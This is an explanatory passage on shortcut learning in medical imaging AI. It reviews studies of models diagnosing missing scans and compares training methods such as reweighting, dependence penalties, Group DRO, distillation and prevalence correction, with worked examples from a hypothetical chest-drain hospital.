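A description can also sway a model that has the image, as networks can read such traits from the film itself. In one case in *MedQA-MM* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini had the scans of a 52-year-old woman with breathlessness, but changed its diagnosis when a mention of race or ethnicity was added to her history. The researchers chose striking cases, so this example doesn't show how often this happens.

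### Whether newer models still do this

These results may not hold for current models. The Stanford team tested models from 2025 and Vohra models from early 2026, and by September 2026 researchers were examining GPT-6 Astra in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026). There is some sign of progress. Gemini-3-Pro readily diagnosed missing images, while its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, almost never did in Vohra's study, where the prompt opened with the same line about an attachment. But Vohra's form asked whether an image was present, which may have reminded the model to check. Asadi and colleagues also found that newer versions of a model sometimes had higher mirage rates than older ones.

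A test from mid-2026 covers newer models, but it supplies the scans, so it can't measure mirages. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes RadLE 2.0, which gave 16 models 200 radiology cases. Models earned full points for a confident right answer, lost as many for a confident wrong one, and scored zero for "I don't know". Claude Fable 5 scored highest among the models, with 758 of 2,000 points, compared with 988.7 for radiologists. Gemini 3 Pro came close to the radiologists on accuracy alone. Several models would have scored much higher if they had admitted uncertainty more often, so the tendency to answer regardless had persisted through at least one new generation of models.

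### From benchmarks to clinics

There is strong evidence that a high score on these benchmarks doesn't establish that a model can read scans, and rankings based on these scores may change once questions that can be answered from the text alone are removed. The amount of harm the same fault does in a clinic is much less certain, because none of these studies followed patients or counted how often an image fails to reach a model.

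The format of a test can cause failures. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) argue in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* that this happened in an earlier study, in which ChatGPT Health underrated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. That study forced the model to pick one of four letters and didn't let it ask questions, which is not how people use a chatbot. The missing-image tests have a similar weakness when the prompt claims there is an attachment. Asadi and colleagues noticed that the ordinary chat versions of these models detected a missing image more often than the programming interfaces did, but not when the prompt mentioned an attachment.

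Hospital software, however, uses the programming interfaces and may well refer to an attachment that then fails to load. An ordinary program can check that a file has arrived before it calls the model, but it can't check that the model used the file. To test this, Asadi and colleagues suggest running each case with and without the image and distrusting an answer that stays the same. They report that a cardiac system built on this principle had a mirage rate of zero and was as accurate as before. A correct answer may also stay the same when the history alone makes the diagnosis clear, so a hospital would have to decide how many unchanged answers its doctors can review.

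*Position: Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI* argues that benchmarks should be used only to select candidate models, because some systems with excellent scores have failed in practice and others with modest scores have helped patients. Some hospitals are already cautious. An executive of Aster DM Healthcare told The National that the group's radiologists use algorithms to find urgent cases sooner, but that it does not use chatbots in its hospital operations.

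## Training methods compared

Running a case with and without the image can expose a shortcut in a finished model. Researchers have also proposed many training methods to prevent the model from learning the shortcut in the first place. Most papers test one method on their own choice of data, so their results are hard to compare. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, February 2026) compares ordinary training and nine alternatives on the same tests.

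The two researchers, who work in Tübingen, used three public image collections. Each had a task and a spurious attribute.

| Images | Task | Spurious attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (Morpho-MNIST) | 0–4 or 5–9 | thin or thick strokes |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | effusion or none | patient's sex |
| Retinal scans (OCT) | drusen (deposits under the retina) or none | an artificial filter that weakens one band of fine detail |

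Müller and Berens selected training images so that the attribute matched the label 95% of the time. In the X-rays, for example, 95% of one sex and 5% of the other had an effusion. The odds of an effusion were therefore 19 in one group and 1/19 in the other, a ratio of 361. In the invented hospital with the chest drains, the odds of a collapsed lung are 80/18 with a drain and 20/882 without, a ratio of 196. Müller and Berens defend the extreme 95% setting by pointing to the COVID-19 collections, where sick and healthy patients came from different sources.

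Every model was tested on the collection's own test images, on a balanced set in which the attribute was unrelated to the label, and on an inverted set in which 95% of the images went against the pattern in the training data. A model that ignores the attribute should do about equally well on all three.

### Reweighting the rare combinations

The simplest remedy changes how much each training image counts. If y is the disease and s the spurious attribute, the weight is

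w(y, s) = P(y) P(s) / P(y, s).

The numerator is how common the combination would be if disease and attribute were unrelated, and the denominator is how common it actually is. These are the weights for the invented hospital.

| Films | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, drain | 80 | 0.12 | 9.8 |
| Collapsed lung, no drain | 20 | 4.51 | 90.2 |
| Healthy lung, drain | 18 | 4.90 | 88.2 |
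| Healthy lung, no drain | 882 | 0.92 | 811.8 |

In the weighted data, 10% of patients with a drain have a collapsed lung, and so do 10% of patients without one, so a model can no longer reduce its loss by detecting the drain alone.

The drawback of reweighting is that the model learns about collapsed lungs mostly from 20 films of untreated patients, each of which counts 37 times as much as a film of a treated patient. The effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, is only about 25 for the 100 collapsed lungs. Reweighting would be impossible if the hospital had no untreated cases.

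Müller and Berens rebalance the data similarly, by drawing images of the rare combinations more often. This repeats the same few images without adding new ones.

### Separating the disease from the attribute

Other methods in the benchmark change the representation. The network turns each image into only four numbers. Two of them, z₁, predict the disease, and the other two, z₂, predict the attribute. Training minimises

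L = L_class + λ D(z₁, z₂),

where L_class is the average loss of the two predictions, D measures how strongly z₁ and z₂ depend on each other, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The aim is for everything about the patient's sex to end up in z₂, which the disease prediction doesn't use.

One choice for D is mutual information, which is zero only if the two parts are independent. Nobody can calculate it exactly for a network's representations, so an extra network T estimates it from below:

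MI(z₁, z₂) ≥ E_same[T] − ln E_shuffled[e^T].

The first average is over pairs of z₁ and z₂ from the same image, and the second is over pairs from different images. If T can learn to give higher values to pairs from the same image, z₁ and z₂ still share information. This method, called MINE, is slow because T needs many training steps of its own.

Distance correlation needs no extra network. For a batch of N images, the program calculates how far apart each pair of images lies in z₁ and in z₂, and centres both tables of distances so that their rows and columns average zero. With A and B as the centred tables,

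dCov(z₁, z₂) = √(Σ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ / N²),

dCor = dCov(z₁, z₂) / √[dCov(z₁, z₁) dCov(z₂, z₂)].

The result is high if images that lie far apart in one part also tend to lie far apart in the other.

When the training data are skewed, this penalty pushes the network away from the representation the researchers want, in which z₁ records effusion perfectly and z₂ records sex perfectly. Effusion and sex match in 95% of the training films, so even this representation would have a distance correlation of 0.9 between z₁ and z₂. In rebalanced data, the correlation would be 0. The penalty should therefore work better with rebalancing than alone.

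The benchmark also includes gradient reversal, which Brown and colleagues used on age, and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). As defined in the paper, MMD compares the distribution of values in z₁ with the distribution in z₂ and is zero when they are the same. An exact copy of z₁ would have the same distribution, so a low value doesn't show that z₁ and z₂ are independent.

### What the benchmark found

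The table gives the average AUROCs for the two medical tasks.

| Method | Effusion, balanced | Effusion, inverted | Drusen, balanced | Drusen, inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Gradient reversal | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Gradient reversal and rebalancing | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
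| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Mutual information and rebalancing | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| MMD | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| MMD and rebalancing | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

Müller and Berens conclude that the best models combine rebalancing with a separated representation, and that these outperform rebalancing alone. The evidence for an advantage over rebalancing alone comes mostly from the retinal scans, where the attribute was an artificial filter. Distance correlation with rebalancing reached 0.98 on the inverted images in every fold of the cross-validation, while rebalancing alone averaged 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.09. On the chest X-rays, where the attribute was the patient's sex, the only natural one in the medical data, the scores were 0.85 and 0.84, with standard deviations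 of 0.04 and 0.05, so the difference could easily be chance. On the digits, the scores were 0.98 and 0.97.

Distance correlation did need rebalancing, as the calculation above suggests. Without rebalancing, it scored 0.49 on inverted X-rays, hardly better than ordinary training. But the same argument applies to mutual information, which did well without rebalancing, so the argument can't be the whole explanation.

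The methods differed more in their representations. To test whether z₁ still contained the patient's sex, the researchers predicted the sex for each film as the most common one among the 30 films with the most similar z₁. On the balanced test films, this prediction was correct 85% of the time after ordinary training, 67% after rebalancing, and 54% after rebalancing with distance correlation, which is close to guessing. On the retinal scans, rebalancing only slightly reduced the accuracy of detecting the filter, from 84% to 80%.

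Information about sex that remains in the representation matters less for a finished model that already predicts well, since a network can encode information without using it. It matters more if somebody fits a new last layer to the representation to predict another disease, because the new layer can learn to use sex as a shortcut again if sex and that disease are correlated in the new data.

The penalties helped mainly when the confounding was strong. Müller and Berens varied how often the attribute matched the label, always testing on images with that relationship inverted. For the digits, no method gained much until the attribute matched the label in more than 85% of images, and for the retinal scans the gains began at around 90%. At 98%, the best methods gained 40 to 50 points on the retinal scans. On the chest X-rays, several methods already helped at 70% to 85%, so no single threshold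 for using the penalties fits all three datasets.

The choice between the two best methods may depend on training time. On the chest X-rays, MINE took 52 minutes, distance correlation with rebalancing took 3 minutes, and ordinary training took 6 minutes.

### Training for the worst-off group

Müller and Berens did not test group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which also needs the disease and the attribute for every training image. It divides the images into groups, one for each combination, and looks for the weights θ that solve

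min over θ of max over g of E[loss | group g].

In the invented hospital, the model that outputs 82% for patients with a drain and 2.2% for the rest has a low average loss, 0.143. Its average loss among the 20 untreated patients is 3.81, and Group DRO would train to reduce that loss. Changing the outputs to fit the untreated patients better raises the loss in other groups. A model that uses only the drain gets its lowest possible worst-group loss by giving everyone 50%, which makes the loss 0.693 in all four groups. A model has to use the lung to get below 0.693 in every group. The resulting outputs aren't calibrated to the hospital's prevalence, so they need recalibration before a doctor can read them as risks.

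Group DRO remains weak when a group is small. A large network can memorise 20 films, which leaves almost no training loss for Group DRO to reduce in that group, even if the network fails on new untreated patients.

Just Train Twice does not need attribute labels. It trains an ordinary model, finds the images the model gets wrong, and trains again with more weight on them. In the invented hospital, these would include the images of most untreated patients, but also any mislabeled image.

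### Using differences between hospitals

Invariant risk minimisation needs to know where each image came from instead of whether it shows a drain. Das and Tan (2026), in *From Signals to Causes*, set out the idea for clinical risk models. The hospitals or scanners are "environments" e, φ turns the input X into a representation, and h makes the prediction. Training minimises

Σₑ Eₑ[loss(h(φ(X)), Y)]

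on the condition that Pₑ(Y | φ(X)) is the same in every environment. Patients with the same representation must have the same risk wherever they are.

The drain fails this condition if the training data include both the invented hospital and its counterpart emergency department, because patients whose films show no drain have a 2.2% risk in one and a 10% risk in the other. If both places used drains in the same way, the drain would meet the condition and training would not remove the shortcut.

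The condition can also reject a useful sign of disease, because the risk associated with the same lung finding changes with prevalence. Das and Tan treat it as equivalent to a second condition, that patients with the same disease state have the same distribution of representations on every scanner. In their causal model, where the scanner has no connection with the disease, the second condition does imply the first. The first doesn't imply the second, because a representation could also record the image's brightness, which varies by scanner, without changing any patient's risk. Between hospitals with different prevalence, the second condition no longer implies the first, and only the second would keep the lung finding. Their article reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how well either condition works on patients.

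### Retraining only the last layer

Last-layer retraining assumes that an ordinary network has learned about the lung as well as the drain, and that the fault lies in how the final step combines them. The developer freezes the representation φ and fits new final weights v on a small set with equal numbers of films in each group:

v* = argmin over v of the average loss of v · φ(x).

Only this small set needs drain labels. In the invented hospital it could hold at most 72 films, because the rarest combination has 18.

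Kina and Petersen tested last-layer retraining in their chest-drain experiment. They score a model by the harmonic mean of its AUROC on films that follow the training pattern and its AUROC on films that break it. This score is high only when both AUROCs are high. An ordinary network scored 0.37, with AUROCs of 0.995 and 0.226. Last-layer retraining raised the score to 0.56, with AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.45, though results varied a lot between runs. The second AUROC is still below chance, so the new last layer continued to use the drain. Retraining helped little or not at all with two frozen foundation models.

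### Learning from a specialist teacher

A developer may be able to assemble a few dozen clean images even when cleaning the whole collection is impossible. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, train a "teacher" network on such a set. A "student" network then learns from the large, contaminated collection, with a penalty for departing from the teacher's predictions:

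L = L_CE + Σᵢ αᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ qᵢ).

L_CE is the usual cross-entropy. Small classifiers attached to the inner layers of both networks give the student's prediction pᵢ and the teacher's prediction qᵢ. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how much the two predictions differ.

Suppose a spurious mark raises the student's predicted probability of disease for a sick patient from 65% to 95%, while the teacher, which relies on the lung, predicts 60%. This increase lowers the cross-entropy by 0.38 and raises the divergence from the teacher by 0.33 in each layer where it appears. A penalty on the final output alone would not cancel the gain, but penalties on several layers would. The experiments fit this reasoning, although the real predictions differ from layer to layer.

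Boland and colleagues added three kinds of artificial mark to chest X-rays from CheXpert and to skin images: faint noise over the whole image, a small square in a fixed place, and a square whose place varied. They measured the gap in sensitivity between images that followed the training pattern and images that broke it. These are the gaps for collapsed lung when the mark matched the label 95% of the time.

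| Training | Noise | Fixed square | Moving square |
|---|---|---|---|
| On films without marks | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Ordinary | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Group DRO | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Just Train Twice | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| Specialist teacher | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

The teacher clearly helped, but the comparison was biased in its favor because the teacher trained on unmarked films, while the other methods had only the marked data. The researchers also ran Group DRO and Just Train Twice with the recommended settings, without tuning them, and Kina and Petersen point out that such methods are very sensitive to their settings.

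Guidance inside the network was essential. When the fixed square appeared on every sick patient's film and on no healthy patient's, penalties on five inner layers and the output left a gap of 0.08, compared with 0.66 for a penalty on the output alone. This may be because noise made the network overconfident from the earliest layers, while squares did so only in later ones.

The teacher used 20% of the original training data in the main experiments, but 5% of the skin collection, or 56 images, was enough to reduce the bias considerably. Films from a different hospital also reduced the bias, though the teacher needed more of them.

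### Correcting for prevalence in each group

In September 2026, Kina and Petersen proposed correcting a trained network's scores without changing the network itself. In the invented hospital, 82% of patients with a drain and 2.2% of the others have a collapsed lung, and ordinary training builds this difference into the scores. The correction estimates what the scores would be if both groups had the same prevalence π*. It adjusts for prevalence in the same way as between two hospitals, but separately for each group. It divides the model's odds by the odds of disease in the patient's group and multiplies the result by the odds at π*. With π* at 10%, this divides the odds by 40 for a patient with a drain and multiplies them by 4.9 for a patient without one. Together these factors cancel the 196-fold difference between the groups' odds of disease.

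In a hypothetical example, one patient has a drain in place and a lung that looks healthy, while another is untreated and has the thin rim of a collapsed lung. The appearance of the lung multiplies the odds of disease by 0.2 for the first patient and by 10 for the second.

| | Drain, healthy-looking lung | No drain, visible rim |
|---|---|---|
| Odds in the patient's group | 4.44 | 0.023 |
| Factor from the lung | 0.2 | 10 |
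| Model's risk | 47% | 18% |
| Corrected risk | 2.2% | 53% |

The uncorrected model ranks the treated patient ahead of the one who needs a drain. The correction reverses their order without retraining, and a different π* would change the percentages but not the order.

Kina and Petersen fitted one correction curve for films with a drain and another for films without. This raised the ordinary network's AUROC from 0.23 to 0.73 on films that broke the training pattern and lowered it from 0.995 to 0.73 on films that followed it. The harmonic mean of the two AUROCs, also 0.73, was the best of all the methods they tried on that network and well above that of last-layer retraining. On a second collection, the correction also outperformed a method that needs boxes drawn around the diseased areas.

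They conclude that the representation still contained signs of disease and that the main problem was the final classifier. The 0.73 supports the first conclusion, because a network that detected only drains would give everyone a risk of 10% after the correction, and both AUROCs would be 0.5. But the correction shifts all patients with a drain together and all patients without one together, so the order within each group doesn't change. If the network learned too little from its few untreated cases to recognise a thin rim, the rim still won't raise the score.

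The results for the two foundation models are harder to interpret. After correction, both scored higher on films that broke the pattern than on films that followed it (0.87 versus 0.76 for one model, 0.89 versus 0.73 for the other). The correction may have gone too far, so that a drain now counted as evidence against disease. Treated lungs may also have re-expanded and become harder to recognise as diseased.

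Using the correction requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain. If a program wrongly marks the untreated patient in the table as having one, his corrected risk is 0.6% instead of 53%. Kina and Petersen's drain detector had an AUROC of 0.84 on 60 images. They excluded films it classified with low confidence, but a hospital would have to assess those patients too.

The second method needs drain labels only during training. It adds a penalty if sick patients with a drain have a different average score from those without one, and does the same for healthy patients. On one of the foundation models, it reached AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.89, the best balance in the study. All these AUROCs come from test sets of 100 images, so small differences between methods mean little.

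### When nobody has labelled the shortcut

Most of these methods require someone to suspect the signal and record it.

| Method | Needed for training | Needed for each new patient |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting, rebalancing, Group DRO | attribute of every image | nothing |
| Dependence penalties, gradient reversal | attribute of every image | nothing |
| Invariant risk minimisation | source of every image, and a signal that varies between sources | nothing |
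| Last-layer retraining | attribute in a small balanced set | nothing |
| Specialist teacher | a small set free of the shortcut | nothing |
| Prevalence correction | attribute in a validation set | the attribute |

Distillation partly answers this objection, because nobody has to label the large collection. Boland and colleagues also found that one teacher could protect a student against two marks at once. But someone still has to know what a clean image looks like. The student was noticeably worse when the noise or the fixed square remained on the images of just 5% of the teacher's sick patients, though the moving square did little harm at 15%. The researchers had added these marks themselves, so they could produce clean images by leaving them out. But real CheXpert films of collapsed lungs often show drains, and both networks could have learned to use any that remained in the teacher's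 set.

Another approach is to train the network to recognise where the disease is or what it is. In *Beyond Classification*, Bai, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that a standard image transformer could classify breast ultrasound scans reliably even though its representation was most similar to patches outside the tumour. They pretrained networks either to outline the diseased area or to match images with medical text, and report that both methods directed the networks' attention to the disease. Neither method requires a list of shortcuts, but outlining requires experts to draw the outlines used for training. Outlining also wouldn't stop a network from using a scanner's contrast inside the outlined area.

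When a model uses one disease as a shortcut for predicting another, *RoentMod* adds a finding to an existing X-ray to generate combinations missing from the training data. This helps when the generator can reproduce the relevant signal, but a developer must still think to request it.

### When one signal replaces another

Removing a known signal can make an unknown one more predictive. In the invented hospital, suppose 15 of the 20 untreated patients had their X-rays taken on a portable machine, compared with one in ten of everyone else. In the original data, 23% of the X-rays of collapsed lungs and 10% of those of healthy lungs come from that machine, so a rule that uses only the machine has an AUROC of 0.57. Reweighting to remove the drain signal gives those 15 X-rays more influence. In the weighted data, the portable machine's share rises to 69% for collapsed lungs but stays at 10% for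 healthy ones, and the same rule's AUROC rises to 0.79.

Müller and Berens acknowledge that models can start relying on other spurious signals, and that their benchmark controls only one. Similarly, Khani and Liang found that a network that could no longer use hair colour became more sensitive to earrings.

Knee X-rays can contain many such signals. In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained ordinary networks on knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American research project, to predict which patients avoided beer or refried beans. The AUROCs were 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. Knee X-rays don't directly show what a person drinks, but Medical Independent (2025) mentions differences in X-ray equipment as one source of the misleading patterns. People who avoid beer may also differ in age,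 sex or weight, which could leave traces in the bones and tissue around the knee.

Healthcare in Europe quotes Hill as saying that the algorithm could even learn the year an X-ray was taken. ZME Science reports that networks still found such patterns after the researchers extensively processed the images to make them more alike. A developer who balanced the data by clinic could therefore still be left with spurious signals from the year, the machine and the patients' ages, all correlated with one another. Balancing the data on all of these at once soon leaves some combinations with no patients.

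None of the recent methods fully answers this objection. Distillation comes closest, because a clean teacher does not teach the student to rely on any mark, including unlisted ones. But its tests covered at most two artificial marks at a time, far fewer than a hospital's films may contain.

### Lower scores at the training hospital

A model that doesn't use the shortcut will often score lower at the site where it was trained. Suppose a network uses only the lung, and flags 70% of collapsed lungs and 10% of healthy ones whether or not there is a drain. Its AUROC is 0.80 in both the invented hospital and the emergency department. The rule that looks only for drains has an AUROC of 0.89 in the hospital, so a developer who chose by the internal score would pick it, even though its AUROC is only 0.50 in the emergency department.

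The benchmark seems to contradict this, but its test films did not share the extreme link with sex that the researchers had built into the training data. On those films, which came from CheXpert's own test set, rebalancing raised the AUROC for effusion from 0.79 to 0.88. The benchmark has no test set with the training pattern, so it can't show what a hospital with that pattern would lose. Kina and Petersen's experiment can show this loss, because the fall from 0.995 to 0.73 happened on the kind of films that made up three-quarters of their training data.

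No method can avoid this loss when the higher score came from the shortcut, and a hospital shouldn't want that score back. Boland and colleagues' results suggest that real diagnostic ability can fall only slightly. On X-rays without any marks, the student trained with the fixed square scored 0.749, compared with 0.754 for a network trained without it.

The objection is stronger when the attribute also carries real information about risk, as age often does. Setting the same prevalence for old and young patients would then discard a true difference, so a hospital should correct each age group to its actual prevalence instead of a common π*.
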